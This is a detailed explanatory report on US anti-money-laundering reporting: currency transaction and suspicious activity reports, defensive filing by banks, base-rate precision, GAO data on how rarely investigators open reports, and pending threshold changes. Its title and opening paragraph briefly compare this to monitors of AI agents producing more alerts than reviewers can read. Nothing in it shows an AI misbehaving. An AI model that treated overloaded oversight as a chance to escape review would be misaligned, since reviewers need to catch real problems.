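# Defensive Filing: Why Banks Send Millions of Low-Value Reports, and Whether Monitoring of AI Agents Would Do the Same

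## What banks must report, and how many reports they file

Defensive filing means reporting a customer to the government to protect the filer from penalties or criticism, when the filer does not really suspect the activity. The term comes from American banking, where financial institutions send the Treasury more than 26 million reports a year on large cash transactions and suspected crime. Critics argue that a good share of these reports serve only the institutions that file them. Defenders reply that investigators search the reports millions of times a year and use them to build cases. A similar dispute is possible over AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, because a monitor that adds up an agent's small actions may also raise more warnings than its reviewers can read.

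The duty to report goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress meant to hinder tax evaders and organized criminals who launder money. A bank sees every deposit and transfer its customers make, and the government ordinarily does not, so the Act in effect deputizes financial institutions, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's analysis of filing trends, *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look*, describes it. Congress has amended the law many times, notably through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Casinos, money transmitters, securities firms and insurers now file reports too.

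### Cash above $10,000

The simpler of the two main reports is the currency transaction report, or CTR. Under *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, a financial institution must report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash (casinos have their own rule). The institution must also add up the cash transactions that one person makes in a day, a step called aggregation, and test the total against the same limit. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report, but one who makes a single deposit of exactly $10,000 does not.

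The customer's character does not affect whether a bank must report. With some exceptions, the bank files the same report on a restaurant owner who deposits a holiday weekend's takings as on a courier for a drug ring. It must file within 15 days of the transaction and keep a copy for five years, under the eCFR's *Filing of reports*.

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, can lower the limit for a particular place and period. It has done so along the southwest border since early 2025, as part of the administration's campaign against Mexican drug cartels. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the current order runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It requires money services businesses (such as check cashers, currency exchanges and money transmitters) in listed ZIP codes of eight counties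 in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

### Suspicion

The other report is the suspicious activity report, or SAR. It has a dollar floor as well, but an amount of money never triggers it alone. Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file when a transaction, or several taken together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

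- The funds come from illegal activity, or the customer is trying to disguise funds that do.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements. Structuring belongs here: a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to stay under the cash limit sets off no CTR, but a bank that notices the purpose must file a SAR.
- The transaction has no apparent business or lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

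Federal examiners check banks against a manual from the FFIEC, the council through which the banking agencies coordinate their examinations. The manual's chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists other reporting minimums. A bank must report a crime by an insider at any amount, a crime of $5,000 or more when it can identify a suspect, and a crime of $25,000 or more even when it cannot. For money services businesses, the eCFR sets a $2,000 minimum for reporting suspicious transactions. Any of these institutions may also report suspicious activity below its minimum.

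A bank has 30 days to file a report from the day it first detects facts that may require one. If it has not identified a suspect, it may take up to 30 more days to do so, for a maximum of 60. If the laundering is ongoing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a SAR, or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. If it receives a subpoena for a SAR, it must refuse to produce it and must notify FinCEN. Lawmakers wanted to avoid tipping off suspects, spoiling investigations and endangering the people who file. On September 2, 2026, five federal agencies clarified what the ban covers, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* (2026). A bank may ask a customer where money came from, or explain that it is closing an account over suspected fraud,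 so long as it does not reveal the SAR. Customers may now guess more often that a report exists, but they still have no way to find out, so they cannot correct one that is wrong.

Anyone can check whether a CTR is required by counting the cash, but whether a SAR is required is a judgment on which two careful people can disagree. Suppose a retired teacher who has never sent money abroad wires $7,000 to a cousin overseas. One bank officer might accept the family connection as a reasonable explanation, while another might suspect that the teacher is a fraud victim or a go-between for criminals. The duty also covers activity the bank "has reason to suspect," so a bank can break the rule without having suspected anything, if the facts it had should have made it suspicious. Examiners review that question afterward, sometimes already knowing whether the transaction turned out to be criminal.

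Banks also face more legal risk from not filing than from filing. The regulation shields a bank from liability to anyone for filing a report, even a voluntary one, while failure to file may violate the Bank Secrecy Act. This imbalance shows why banks have room to file defensively mostly with SARs.

The dollar thresholds for reporting may soon rise. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department was working on increases, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. He wants to combine higher thresholds with some credit to institutions for how long they have known a client. The committee's chairman had complained that the thresholds were decades old and that a Treasury report on updating them was five years overdue. FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' compliance programs in April 2026, but the proposal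 would not change the SAR and CTR reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

### Who receives the reports

Both kinds of report go to FinCEN, which stores them in a database that other agencies can search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to its search tool. They include police forces, regulators and national security agencies, and their staff ran more than 2.52 million searches in the year. Some federal agencies have connected the data to their own systems and ran another 61.38 million searches. Each search covers the whole database, so these totals do not show how often investigators open any given report.

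Other countries have similar intake offices, known as financial intelligence units, and 182 of them belong to an international network called the Egmont Group. Foreign units sent FinCEN 1,131 requests for information in fiscal 2025, and FinCEN sent 539 of its own.

### How many reports

FinCEN counts by the federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

| Report | FY 2022 | FY 2023 | FY 2024 | FY 2025 |
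|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | 4.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Currency transaction reports | 20.6 million | 20.9 million | 20.5 million | 21.5 million |

About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN. Over these four years, SAR filings grew by roughly 12% and CTR filings by about 4%. In 2025, filers sent an average of about 13,000 SARs a day, and about four and a half CTRs for each SAR. FinCEN also receives smaller numbers of other reports, including 1.8 million annual declarations of foreign bank accounts and 420,400 reports from ordinary businesses that took more than $10,000 in cash.

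The web version of FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* breaks the SARs down by filer. Banks, credit unions and other depository institutions filed 2.8 million, money services businesses 1.26 million, casinos and card clubs 77,000, and insurance companies 6,000. Filers also mark the kinds of activity they suspect, often more than one per report. They marked money laundering on 2 million SARs, fraud on 1.8 million and structuring on 1.25 million. So about a quarter of all SARs concern, at least in part, customers who seem to be evading reporting requirements, which means the cash rule leads to SARs as well as its own reports.

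These totals are uncertain because sources disagree. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an accounting firm's summary that also draws on FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million SARs for calendar year 2025, about 700,000 fewer than FinCEN's fiscal-year figure. The difference in reporting period does not explain the gap. Filings rose almost 8% by the firm's own numbers, so the later period should have the higher total. Presumably the two tallies treat some class of filings differently. Both counts exceed four million a year, and Forvis Mazars puts the total since the form began in 1996 at more than 47 million.

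### FinCEN's warning of 2005

In April 2005 William Fox, then director of FinCEN, the agency that collects these reports, warned that institutions increasingly saw filing more of them as the way to stay out of trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. In his column in the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group's *The SAR Activity Review* (2005), he wrote that banks of every size had told him they "would rather file than face potential criticism after the fact". He wrote that the resulting "defensive filings" had "little value" and degraded the valuable reports around them. BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, credits Fox with coining the term. He told Congress much the same the next month. According to Bankers' Hotline's *FinCEN Addresses Two BSA Concerns* (2005), he testified that institutions were reporting activity that did not meet the legal test for a SAR and that the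 year's total would far surpass 700,000.

American Banker (2005), a trade newspaper, reported that banks had filed a record 43,469 SARs in March of that year, 40% more than a year earlier. Depository institutions now average more than 230,000 a month. In the years between, FinCEN director Robert Werner told reporters that defensive filing was no longer an issue, though American Banker found observers who did not quite agree.

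Growth in filings does not prove that Fox was right, as he conceded. The Bipartisan Policy Center extended the trend in banks' SARs from before the PATRIOT Act and projected that banks would file around 600,000 in 2014. They filed 927,000, or 55% more, although the Act had not directly widened the range of activity that banks must report. This suggests that something other than the wording of the rule drove the increase. But the projection extends about five years of early data over the next thirteen, and the think tank lists several possible causes, including tougher regulators, natural growth in reportable transactions, and banks erring on the side of filing.

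A deeper difficulty is that the totals don't show what share of reports is defensive, because that depends on what the filer thought, which the form does not record. A bank that files defensively still describes the transaction as suspicious. Fox argued that analytical software cannot weed out defensive reports, because it is often impossible to recognize them without the supporting documents, which stay at the bank unless an agency requests them.

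### Why most flags fall on honest customers

Even without defensive filing, a monitoring system will flag mostly innocent people, because launderers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 launder money. The base rate, or share of customers who are launderers, is 0.1%. If the bank's rule catches 90% of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 90 launderers, misses 10, and raises 999 false alarms among the 99,900 honest customers. The rule's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%.

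In symbols, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of launderers that the rule catches and *f* the share of honest customers that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

With a very small *b*, the false alarms dominate the bottom of the fraction. Changing one figure at a time shows what matters.

| Change to the example | Launderers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
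|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Rule catches every launderer | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Rule wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 of the 100,000 customers launder money | 900 | 990 | 48% |

Catching the last ten launderers barely raises the precision. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their number, or applying the rule to customers among whom laundering is ten times as common, raises it to close to one half.

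A precision of 8.3% can still be useful. A reviewer who checks the 1,089 flagged customers reaches 90 of the 100 launderers and can leave almost 99,000 people alone. Launderers are about 83 times more common in the flagged group than in the customer base as a whole. Whether the flagging is worthwhile depends on how much a review costs, how much harm a missed launderer does, and whether anyone reviews the flagged customers.

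A filing is defensive when an employee finds an ordinary explanation for a customer's money but files anyway out of fear. If the bank reported all 1,089 names in good faith, the reports on the 999 honest customers would be false alarms but not defensive filings.

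## What the $10,000 cash rule picks up

Most CTRs record lawful business, because the cash rule applies to transactions based only on their size. Defenders of the rule accept this, but value CTRs as a record of who handled large sums of cash, when and where, which investigators can consult once a name comes up. Critics answer that banks and other institutions now file more than 20 million CTRs a year, which investigators seldom open.

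### From the counter to the database

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how banks apply the $10,000 rule. Cash reaches a bank through tellers, ATMs and armored-car services, and the bank must add up the day's cash across all its domestic branches. It counts cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $8,000 and withdraws $8,000 on the same day does not trigger a report. Cash that arrives at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day.

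The bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they were made by or for the same person. GAO calls whoever hands over the cash the conductor, and whoever the transaction is for the beneficiary. Suppose a restaurant's manager drops $4,000 into the night-deposit box on Friday and $5,000 on Saturday, and the owner brings $3,000 to a teller on Monday. The bank counts all three as Monday's deposits for the restaurant and must file a CTR for $12,000. The bank also adds up each conductor's transactions. If a bookkeeper deposits $6,000 for each of two unrelated shops on one afternoon, the bookkeeper's $12,000 total passes the limit even though neither shop's does.

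Next the bank verifies who the conductor is and collects the name, address and identification number of each person involved. This is difficult when the conductor is not a customer, because a teller who takes $3,000 from a stranger in the morning cannot know whether the stranger will return with $8,000 in the afternoon. One large bank told GAO that it collects conductors' details from $500 upward because it believes the aggregation rules require it, while three other large banks collect none below $10,000. FinCEN lets a bank tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" instead of naming the conductors, but only if the bank has not identified any of them, each transaction is below the limit, and at least one went through a teller.

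The CTR form has 57 fields, and some of them can hold as many as 999 entries. One large bank described CTRs with more than 750 parties, which it splits by region. Officials at several law enforcement agencies told GAO that such reports can combine unrelated transactions, so investigators cannot follow the money. Some fields are optional, but FinCEN expects banks to fill in whatever they know, and they mostly do. Banks reported the customer's gender on 77% of CTRs from fiscal 2019 to 2023, although GAO estimated that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use it.

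Software does much of the adding up, but staff at many banks still check the totals. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file, and GAO calculated from FinCEN's cost figures that each costs the filer about $3.40 on average. Three bank and credit union representatives found these estimates reasonable. Other representatives put the cost at between $10 and $81, and one said that the branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes. Casinos have a harder job because many of their customers have no account with them. Industry representatives said that staff sometimes use surveillance to add up one player's cash, and that reviewing a single day's CTRs usually takes 7 to 12 hours.

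The institution then sends the form electronically to FinCEN's database. Investigators usually search CTRs and SARs together, by a suspect's name, date of birth or other identifying details. Since June 2024, FinCEN's portal has shown CTRs only from the current year and the previous ten. The FBI and some other agencies keep their own copies indefinitely.

### How the limit came to cover ordinary business

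The Treasury, not Congress, set the $10,000 threshold in a 1972 regulation. The Bank Secrecy Act had told the department to require reports that would be "highly useful" to investigators. FinCEN officials could not show GAO any record of why the Treasury chose that amount, but they suggested it may have come from a 1945 Treasury rule. That rule required banks to report cash dealings above $10,000 each month but let them leave out any they judged legitimate. Today's rule gives banks much less discretion.

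The Treasury has never adjusted the limit for inflation. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 money. A deposit just over the limit today is worth about $1,400 in 1972 money. The rule now covers cash deposits as small as a family restaurant's takings from a busy weekend.

The Treasury also widened the rule in 1987 by adding the aggregation requirement, to counter customers who split their deposits. Congress authorized SARs in 1992. Until SARs came into use, a bank could mark a transaction as suspicious by checking a box on the CTR. SARs replaced that method, but according to GAO the Treasury made only minimal changes to the cash rule in response.

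Filings rose about 62%, from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. GAO says only that inflation may have contributed. Software vendors and some bankers said that automated systems increase filings by finding totals over $10,000 that tellers used to miss. The shift from cash to cards reduces filings, and GAO thinks it may have done so especially in 2020.

About 64% of the CTRs filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023 were for amounts between $10,000 and $20,000. Roughly 60% named at least one business. Fewer than half gave an industry, but among those that did, the most common industries were grocery and other food stores (8.7 million CTRs), restaurants and bars (8.5 million) and gas stations (7.5 million).

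### How many CTRs investigators open

Congress asked for GAO's study in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. GAO obtained FinCEN's data on all 167.5 million CTRs from fiscal 2014 to 2023, along with FinCEN's portal log of the reports that law enforcement users opened or downloaded. Five federal agencies that keep the data on their own systems also supplied logs. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 197 (60%) responded. It weighted the answers because state and local agencies had responded at a higher rate than federal ones. For filers' views, it interviewed 11 trade groups and 13 banks and credit unions, too few to represent the industry.

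Over the ten years, law enforcement users opened about 9.1 million of the 167.5 million CTRs through the portal, or 5.4%. They opened two-thirds of those only once. Agencies had more time to open older reports, but by the end of 2023 they had opened only 7.6% of the CTRs from 2014.

GAO then included the agencies' own systems, but only for fiscal 2023. Investigators opened between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the 167.5 million CTRs that year, or less than 3%. GAO gives a range because it could not match the records in two of the systems to the others, so it could not tell how much they overlapped.

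Critics often quote 5.4% and 3% together, although the first covers ten years on one system and the second covers one year on nearly all of them. GAO could not calculate a ten-year share across all systems because most agencies' own logs did not go back that far. That share could be much higher than 5.4%. If investigators had opened 4 million different CTRs in each of the ten years, it would be about 24%, which would still leave most CTRs unopened. This is a high upper limit, because investigators return to some reports and had fewer to open in the earlier years.

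Agencies open a larger share of some kinds of report than of others. The table shows the share of each kind opened in fiscal 2023, excluding the FBI's own system.

| CTRs | Years of filing | Number filed | Opened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by money services businesses | 2019–2023 | 3.0 million | 9.8% |
| Filed by casinos | 2019–2023 | 8.3 million | 4.3% |
| Filed by banks and credit unions | 2019–2023 | 77.8 million | 2.7% |
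| All filers | 2019–2023 | 90.4 million | 3.1% |
| Naming a car or parts dealer | 2014–2023 | 4.5 million | 2.4% |
| Naming a grocery or other food store | 2014–2023 | 8.7 million | 1.8% |
| Naming a restaurant or bar | 2014–2023 | 8.5 million | 1.6% |
| Naming a gas station | 2014–2023 | 7.5 million | 1.5% |
| All industries | 2014–2023 | 167.5 million | 2.3% |

Each rate is best compared with the overall rate for the same years, because investigators open recent reports more often. Agencies opened CTRs from money services businesses at about three times the average rate. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, are particularly interested in CTRs from check cashers, since business owners who often cash checks there may be hiding the income. Banks and credit unions still filed three-quarters of the CTRs that agencies opened, because they file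 so many. Agencies opened CTRs on gas stations at about two-thirds of the average rate, which is lower but still too high for FinCEN to dismiss those reports as useless.

### What counts as opening a report

A report that GAO counts as "accessed" was not necessarily read. The IRS criminal investigators' own system logs a CTR as accessed whenever a user loads a page that draws information from it, even if the user wanted something else on the page. That system recorded 3.57 million accesses in 2023, compared with about 122,000 by the same agency on FinCEN's portal. Portal users can also download up to 5,000 reports at once, and each counts as accessed. Customs and Border Protection runs some searches automatically.

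The logs also miss some use. The portal's search results display parts of each CTR, but FinCEN records an access only if the user opens or downloads the report. If an investigator downloads a report and shares it with a task force, that counts as one access, however many colleagues read it. GAO's count also leaves out intelligence agencies, FinCEN's own analysts and any CTRs that investigators obtain directly from a bank through legal process. Officials at one agency added that even a search that finds no CTRs can be useful, because their absence may point to weak controls at the bank.

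Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. A more basic objection to judging CTRs by the share that investigators open is that when a bank files one, neither the bank nor FinCEN knows whether its subject will ever come under investigation. Like a telephone directory, a collection of CTRs can be useful even if most people look up only a few of its entries. But each CTR costs the bank money and puts a person's financial details into a database that hundreds of agencies can search. The unopened share is therefore a fair measure of how widely the burden falls on people of no interest to investigators, though a poor measure of what the opened reports are worth.

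### Why banks rarely use the exemptions

Banks can already exempt some customers from the cash rule. In 1994 Congress required the Treasury to create exemptions, which the Treasury did in 1997 and 1998. Banks, government bodies, companies on the major stock exchanges and certain subsidiaries of those companies can qualify. So can other businesses, including firms that regularly withdraw cash to pay their employees. Unless the customer is a bank or government body, its bank must file a one-time form and check every year that the customer still qualifies.

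Few ordinary cash businesses qualify easily for an exemption. About 6,000 companies are listed on the two main exchanges, while CTRs in fiscal 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. An unlisted business does not qualify if more than half its gross revenue comes from activities on FinCEN's ineligible list, which includes lottery sales, gaming, money transmission and selling cars. A gas station that sells lottery tickets and wires money for its customers might well pass that test, but its bank has to find out what share of revenue comes from each activity and keep monitoring it. Smaller banks and credit unions told GAO that many of their business customers could not meet the criteria.

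Representatives of large and regional banks gave a different reason, generally saying that exemptions take more time, cost more and carry more compliance risk than filing. A restaurant that passes the limit once a week costs its bank 52 CTRs a year, or about $177 at the average that GAO derived from FinCEN's estimates. Exempting the restaurant would save that money, but the bank would have to document the exemption and review it every year. An examiner might also later find the exemption improper, and the bank could then face penalties for failing to file a whole series of required reports. A bank that believed its CTRs cost $81 apiece would be spending about $4,200 a year on the same restaurant. Such banks still avoid exemptions, which suggests that either a routine CTR costs them much less than $81 or they greatly fear making a wrong exemption.

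FinCEN's guidance has not removed that fear. In 2008, FinCEN said that banks need not keep separate paperwork for exemption decisions if they had recorded the facts while meeting their other duties. Some bankers still believed they had to do more, and FinCEN officials told GAO that banks must meet all applicable documentation requirements.

A bank that files on a customer it could lawfully exempt acts much like one that files a defensive SAR, because in both cases filing an unnecessary report is safer for the bank than not filing. But a CTR makes no accusation, so it does the customer less harm. Officials who use the reports, from the Secret Service, Homeland Security Investigations and the IRS's criminal investigation division, told GAO that banks should be able to exempt more cash businesses they consider low-risk, such as well-established restaurants and gas stations.

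### The case for the cash rule

Almost every agency that can search CTRs does so. In GAO's survey, 96% had used them over about three years, 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions, and 47% search them in every case as standard practice. Investigators typically use CTRs to develop cases they have already opened, and officials at many agencies said they do not usually begin a case with a CTR.

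CTRs can supply facts that other records lack. A company's bank statement may list a deposit but not show who made it, while the CTR may name the employee who brought in the cash. Homeland Security agents told GAO that they use the reports to find possible accomplices and to identify suspects they know only by a nickname. An FBI analysis covering nearly two years of filings found that about 20% of the main subjects in its organized crime and drug investigations had at least one matching CTR.

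Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed also stressed that criminals know about the limit and change their behavior to avoid it. Many said this exposes them, because a launderer who splits up deposits risks a SAR for structuring. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring each year from fiscal 2019 to 2023, and law enforcement users opened structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. If the officials are right, the share of CTRs that investigators open understates what the rule achieves, because part of its effect comes from launderers trying to avoid CTRs.

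The size of that effect is hard to establish. Many bankers told GAO that some customers cancel or split a transaction when a teller asks for their details, because they dislike handing over personal information. Splitting a deposit to avoid a CTR is a federal crime even if the money was obtained legally. Some structuring SARs therefore concern people who wanted privacy and whose offense exists because of the cash rule.

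The IRS's criminal investigators, the heaviest users of CTRs by GAO's logs, make the most detailed case for keeping the limit at $10,000. In February 2026 the IRS published figures for the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 (IRS 2026). The main subject had a CTR in 66.8% of these investigations, and had one for less than $20,000 in nearly half of all the investigations. The median amounts on CTRs in these investigations ranged from $12,000 to $12,543. Of the investigations with a CTR, 89.1% had at least one in which the bank had added up several transactions from the same day. According to the accompanying fact sheet, *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, small aggregated reports also appeared in most of the investigations that rested solely on a CTR.

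These numbers show that people under investigation often have small CTRs, but not whether the CTRs helped. A subject is counted if the database holds a small CTR on them, and many of the people tax investigators pursue run cash businesses that would generate CTRs anyway. Almost two-thirds of all CTRs are for $20,000 or less, so a suspect with several will usually have one in that range, even if small reports aren't especially revealing. The IRS did not publish the number of investigations that would have lost their only useful report under a higher limit, which is the figure needed to judge the current one.

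GAO's survey comes closer to answering that question. It asked agencies whether they could have used other sources instead. An estimated 90% could have used SARs about something other than structuring, 64% with similar efficiency and 26% with less. About half said ordinary bank records, which investigators can obtain by subpoena, would have been similarly efficient.

Yet 75% of agencies also said that abolishing CTRs and relying on SARs would hurt their work. Both answers can be sincere, since an agency might find SARs good enough in most cases and badly miss CTRs in the rest. Respondents were also describing a period when the cash rule was generating the structuring SARs that 60% of agencies named as an equally efficient substitute. Without the rule, many of those SARs would not be filed.

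Agencies also pay nothing for filing, which influences how many reports they think there should be. In the same survey, 76% said a higher limit would harm their work, while 52% thought a lower one would help. These answers are good evidence that investigators use CTRs, but weaker evidence that the last ten million a year are worth collecting.

### What a higher limit would remove

GAO used the CTRs that institutions had filed to estimate how many they would have filed under other thresholds. With a $20,000 threshold, they would have filed 65% fewer in fiscal 2023. If the Treasury had raised the threshold in line with inflation since 1972, they would have filed at least 90% fewer in every year since 2014. Casinos' filings would have fallen by the largest percentage because a larger share of their CTRs are for amounts close to $10,000.

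GAO concluded that FinCEN could cut unused reports, perhaps by raising the limit, without making CTRs less useful. The IRS's criminal investigators objected, and GAO's counts give them some support. GAO sorted the CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 by amount and counted how many in each band agencies had opened through the portal. Adding up the bands gives the share of all reports, and of opened reports, that would still have been filed under a given limit.

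| Limit | CTRs that institutions would still have filed | Opened CTRs that would still exist | Share of remaining CTRs that agencies opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (actual) | 100% | 100% | 5.4% |
| $20,000 | 36% | 41% | 6.2% |
| $30,000 | 21% | 26% | 6.9% |
| $50,000 | 11% | 16% | 7.8% |
| $72,880 | 7% | 11% | 8.5% |

Doubling the limit would have removed 64% of the reports over the ten years, including 59% of those that investigators opened. The share opened would have risen only slightly, from 5.4% of all reports to 6.2% of the remaining ones. Investigators search by name, so a CTR for $12,000 is almost as likely to come up as one for $40,000. The rate is much higher only above $72,880, and even there agencies left more than nine in ten reports unopened. When GAO asked agencies, 72% saw no difference in usefulness between CTRs above and below $50,000.

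A higher limit would therefore lift a large burden from banks, but it would also cut the number of reports that investigators open almost in proportion. Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful those reports are. If most agencies really could have found the same facts in a SAR or a bank record, losing 59% of the opened CTRs would reduce the benefit by much less than 59%.

Wider exemptions would be somewhat more selective than a $20,000 limit. CTRs naming a food store, a restaurant or bar, or a gas station made up about 15% of filings over the ten years and about 10% of those that agencies opened through the portal. These shares are approximate, because a CTR can name more than one industry and most name none. By these figures, investigators had opened about four of every hundred reports that an exemption would remove, compared with five of every hundred that a $20,000 limit would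 remove. GAO's data show no large class of CTRs that investigators ignore altogether, which may be why GAO told FinCEN to study the unopened reports before deciding which to drop.

The simulations also assume that customers would keep behaving as they do now. Under a $20,000 limit, a launderer who now splits $18,000 into two deposits could deposit it all at once without triggering a CTR. Banks would still have to file a SAR if the deposit looked suspicious, but they would no longer have the splitting as a clue. Institutions filed more than 575,000 SARs in fiscal 2023 reporting attempts to avoid the CTR limit, and a higher limit would presumably eliminate many of them, including those on customers who only wanted privacy. Homeland Security Investigations also worried that a new limit would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the limit.

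### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The limit was still $10,000 in late 2026, nearly five years after the January 2022 deadline for the Treasury's review of it. GAO recommended that FinCEN cut the number of unused CTRs, drop burdensome fields, clarify the aggregation rules and measure how useful CTRs are. FinCEN agreed with all four recommendations, but GAO's published record still lists them as open. FinCEN wrote in June 2025 that it was still doing the analysis and had begun work on a contract for a possible survey of CTRs' usefulness.

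The main proposal in Congress, the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, would triple the CTR limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026) in ABA Banking Journal. The journal is published by the American Bankers Association, which supports the bill. By GAO's counts for the past decade, a $30,000 limit would have removed about 79% of CTRs and about three-quarters of those that investigators opened. Banking bills are harder to pass in the Senate. A package of banking measures that passed the House in July 2026 needs 60 votes there, including some from Democrats, according to Williams (2026), *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*.

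The committee's bill would also raise some SAR minimums, including the $5,000 minimum, which would become $10,000. That change might remove fewer reports than its size suggests, because a nervous bank could keep filing voluntarily below the new minimum. CTR filings would not persist in this way, because the bank's software would stop generating the forms below the new threshold.

The Treasury has promised changes but has not yet published a new threshold. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that the bureau wanted to reduce low-value reporting (National Law Review, *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance*, 2026). In his September remarks, Treasury Secretary Bessent talked about higher thresholds, which Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, described as part of a broader overhaul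 of the anti-money laundering rules. FinCEN's formal proposals have dealt with other things. One issued on November 17 covers only how banks identify the owners of their corporate customers (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026).

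## How an alert becomes a suspicious activity report

Several bank employees usually handle a possible SAR in turn, and any of them can end the case or pass it on. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice about the paperwork that SARs require, divides the work into six stages. The bank runs a monitoring system, reviews the alerts, builds cases from the alerts that look serious, and decides whether each case calls for a SAR. If it decides not to file, it records its reasons. Otherwise, it writes, files and stores the report. FinCEN offers this as a simplified description, and banks need not organize the work this way.

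Suppose a landscaper's customers mostly pay him in cash. His insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on his premises, so he deposits his cash whenever it nears that amount. One spring month he deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $8,900. He has never heard of CTRs, but his bank's software flags anyone who makes three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within 30 days, because that pattern can be a sign of structuring.

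### From the alert to the decision

The alert lists the landscaper's account and the three deposits. A teller may have heard about the insurance, but that conversation is not in the transaction data. Whoever set the rule could have narrowed it, for example by exempting customers whose deposits rise every spring. But a narrower rule might miss a launderer, and the main drawback of a broad rule is more work for the analysts. Baer (2017), speaking for the banking industry, told a House committee that the motive for defensive filing also gave compliance officers a powerful incentive to trigger as many alerts as possible.

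Banks can also make their rules too broad by testing them against their own past reports. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, criticizes programs that try to keep catching every customer the bank has reported before. The group says this produces too many alerts, and that banks should be able to miss some of those past cases in order to find more valuable ones. Its members would save money this way, but the argument is still persuasive. If a bank counts every past SAR as a success, it includes the defensive ones, and it keeps its rules broad enough to generate more of them.

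An analyst then clears the landscaper's alert or escalates it. She can see his account history, which perhaps shows a similar rise the previous spring, and might reasonably clear the alert in a few minutes. But if she clears a launderer's alert, an examiner may later find her name on the decision, while escalating an honest customer's alert only gives a colleague some extra work, and nobody outside the bank hears of it. Her supervisor cannot easily tell whether she escalates out of care or fear, because escalating a doubtful alert is often right.

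If she escalates it, an investigator collects what the bank knows about the landscaper, such as earlier SARs, news reports and his account-opening documents. The investigator usually can't see his accounts at other banks. The PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions share information about suspected laundering, and more than 6,100 had registered in fiscal 2024. But only 48,223 SARs that year mentioned such sharing, about 1% of the total, according to FinCEN.

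The investigator could have the branch ask the landscaper why he deposits as he does, and his answer might end the case. A nervous investigator may prefer not to ask, because a clumsy question could tip off a real criminal, and because the bank can more easily justify reporting an unexplained pattern than one with a plausible explanation in the file.

Some banks give the final decision to a committee. FinCEN estimates that deciding on a new case takes 20 minutes on average, including clerical work, so members will mostly rely on a summary. They see three deposits just under $10,000 and a recommendation from a colleague who has spent longer on the case. A member who argues against filing takes on a risk that the others avoid by agreeing. The 30-day deadline also leaves little time to resolve doubts.

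### The narrative and the follow-up reports

If the bank decides to file, an employee fills in the form, ticking the kinds of suspicious activity and writing a narrative of what happened. In 2019, 44% of narratives took up half a page or less, and another 39% fitted on one page. Some of the longer ones contain little analysis. FinCEN sampled SARs from two of the largest filers that are not banks or credit unions. In 94% of the sampled SARs with long narratives, the extra length came from lists of transactions that the filer seemed to have tracked automatically.

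ACAMS Today's *SAR Optimization for Financial Institutions* (2025), an article in a trade magazine for anti-money-laundering staff, lists what investigators find useful in a report, including the names of the people on the other side of the transactions, outside account numbers, internet addresses, and the source of the money or a statement that the bank doesn't know it. Investigators also want a summary at the top, since they may skip a report if its point isn't clear early on. The article's author works for SAS, which sells analytical software, and she recommends writing reports in a form that such software can process. A bank that files mainly to protect itself has little reason to collect the details investigators want.

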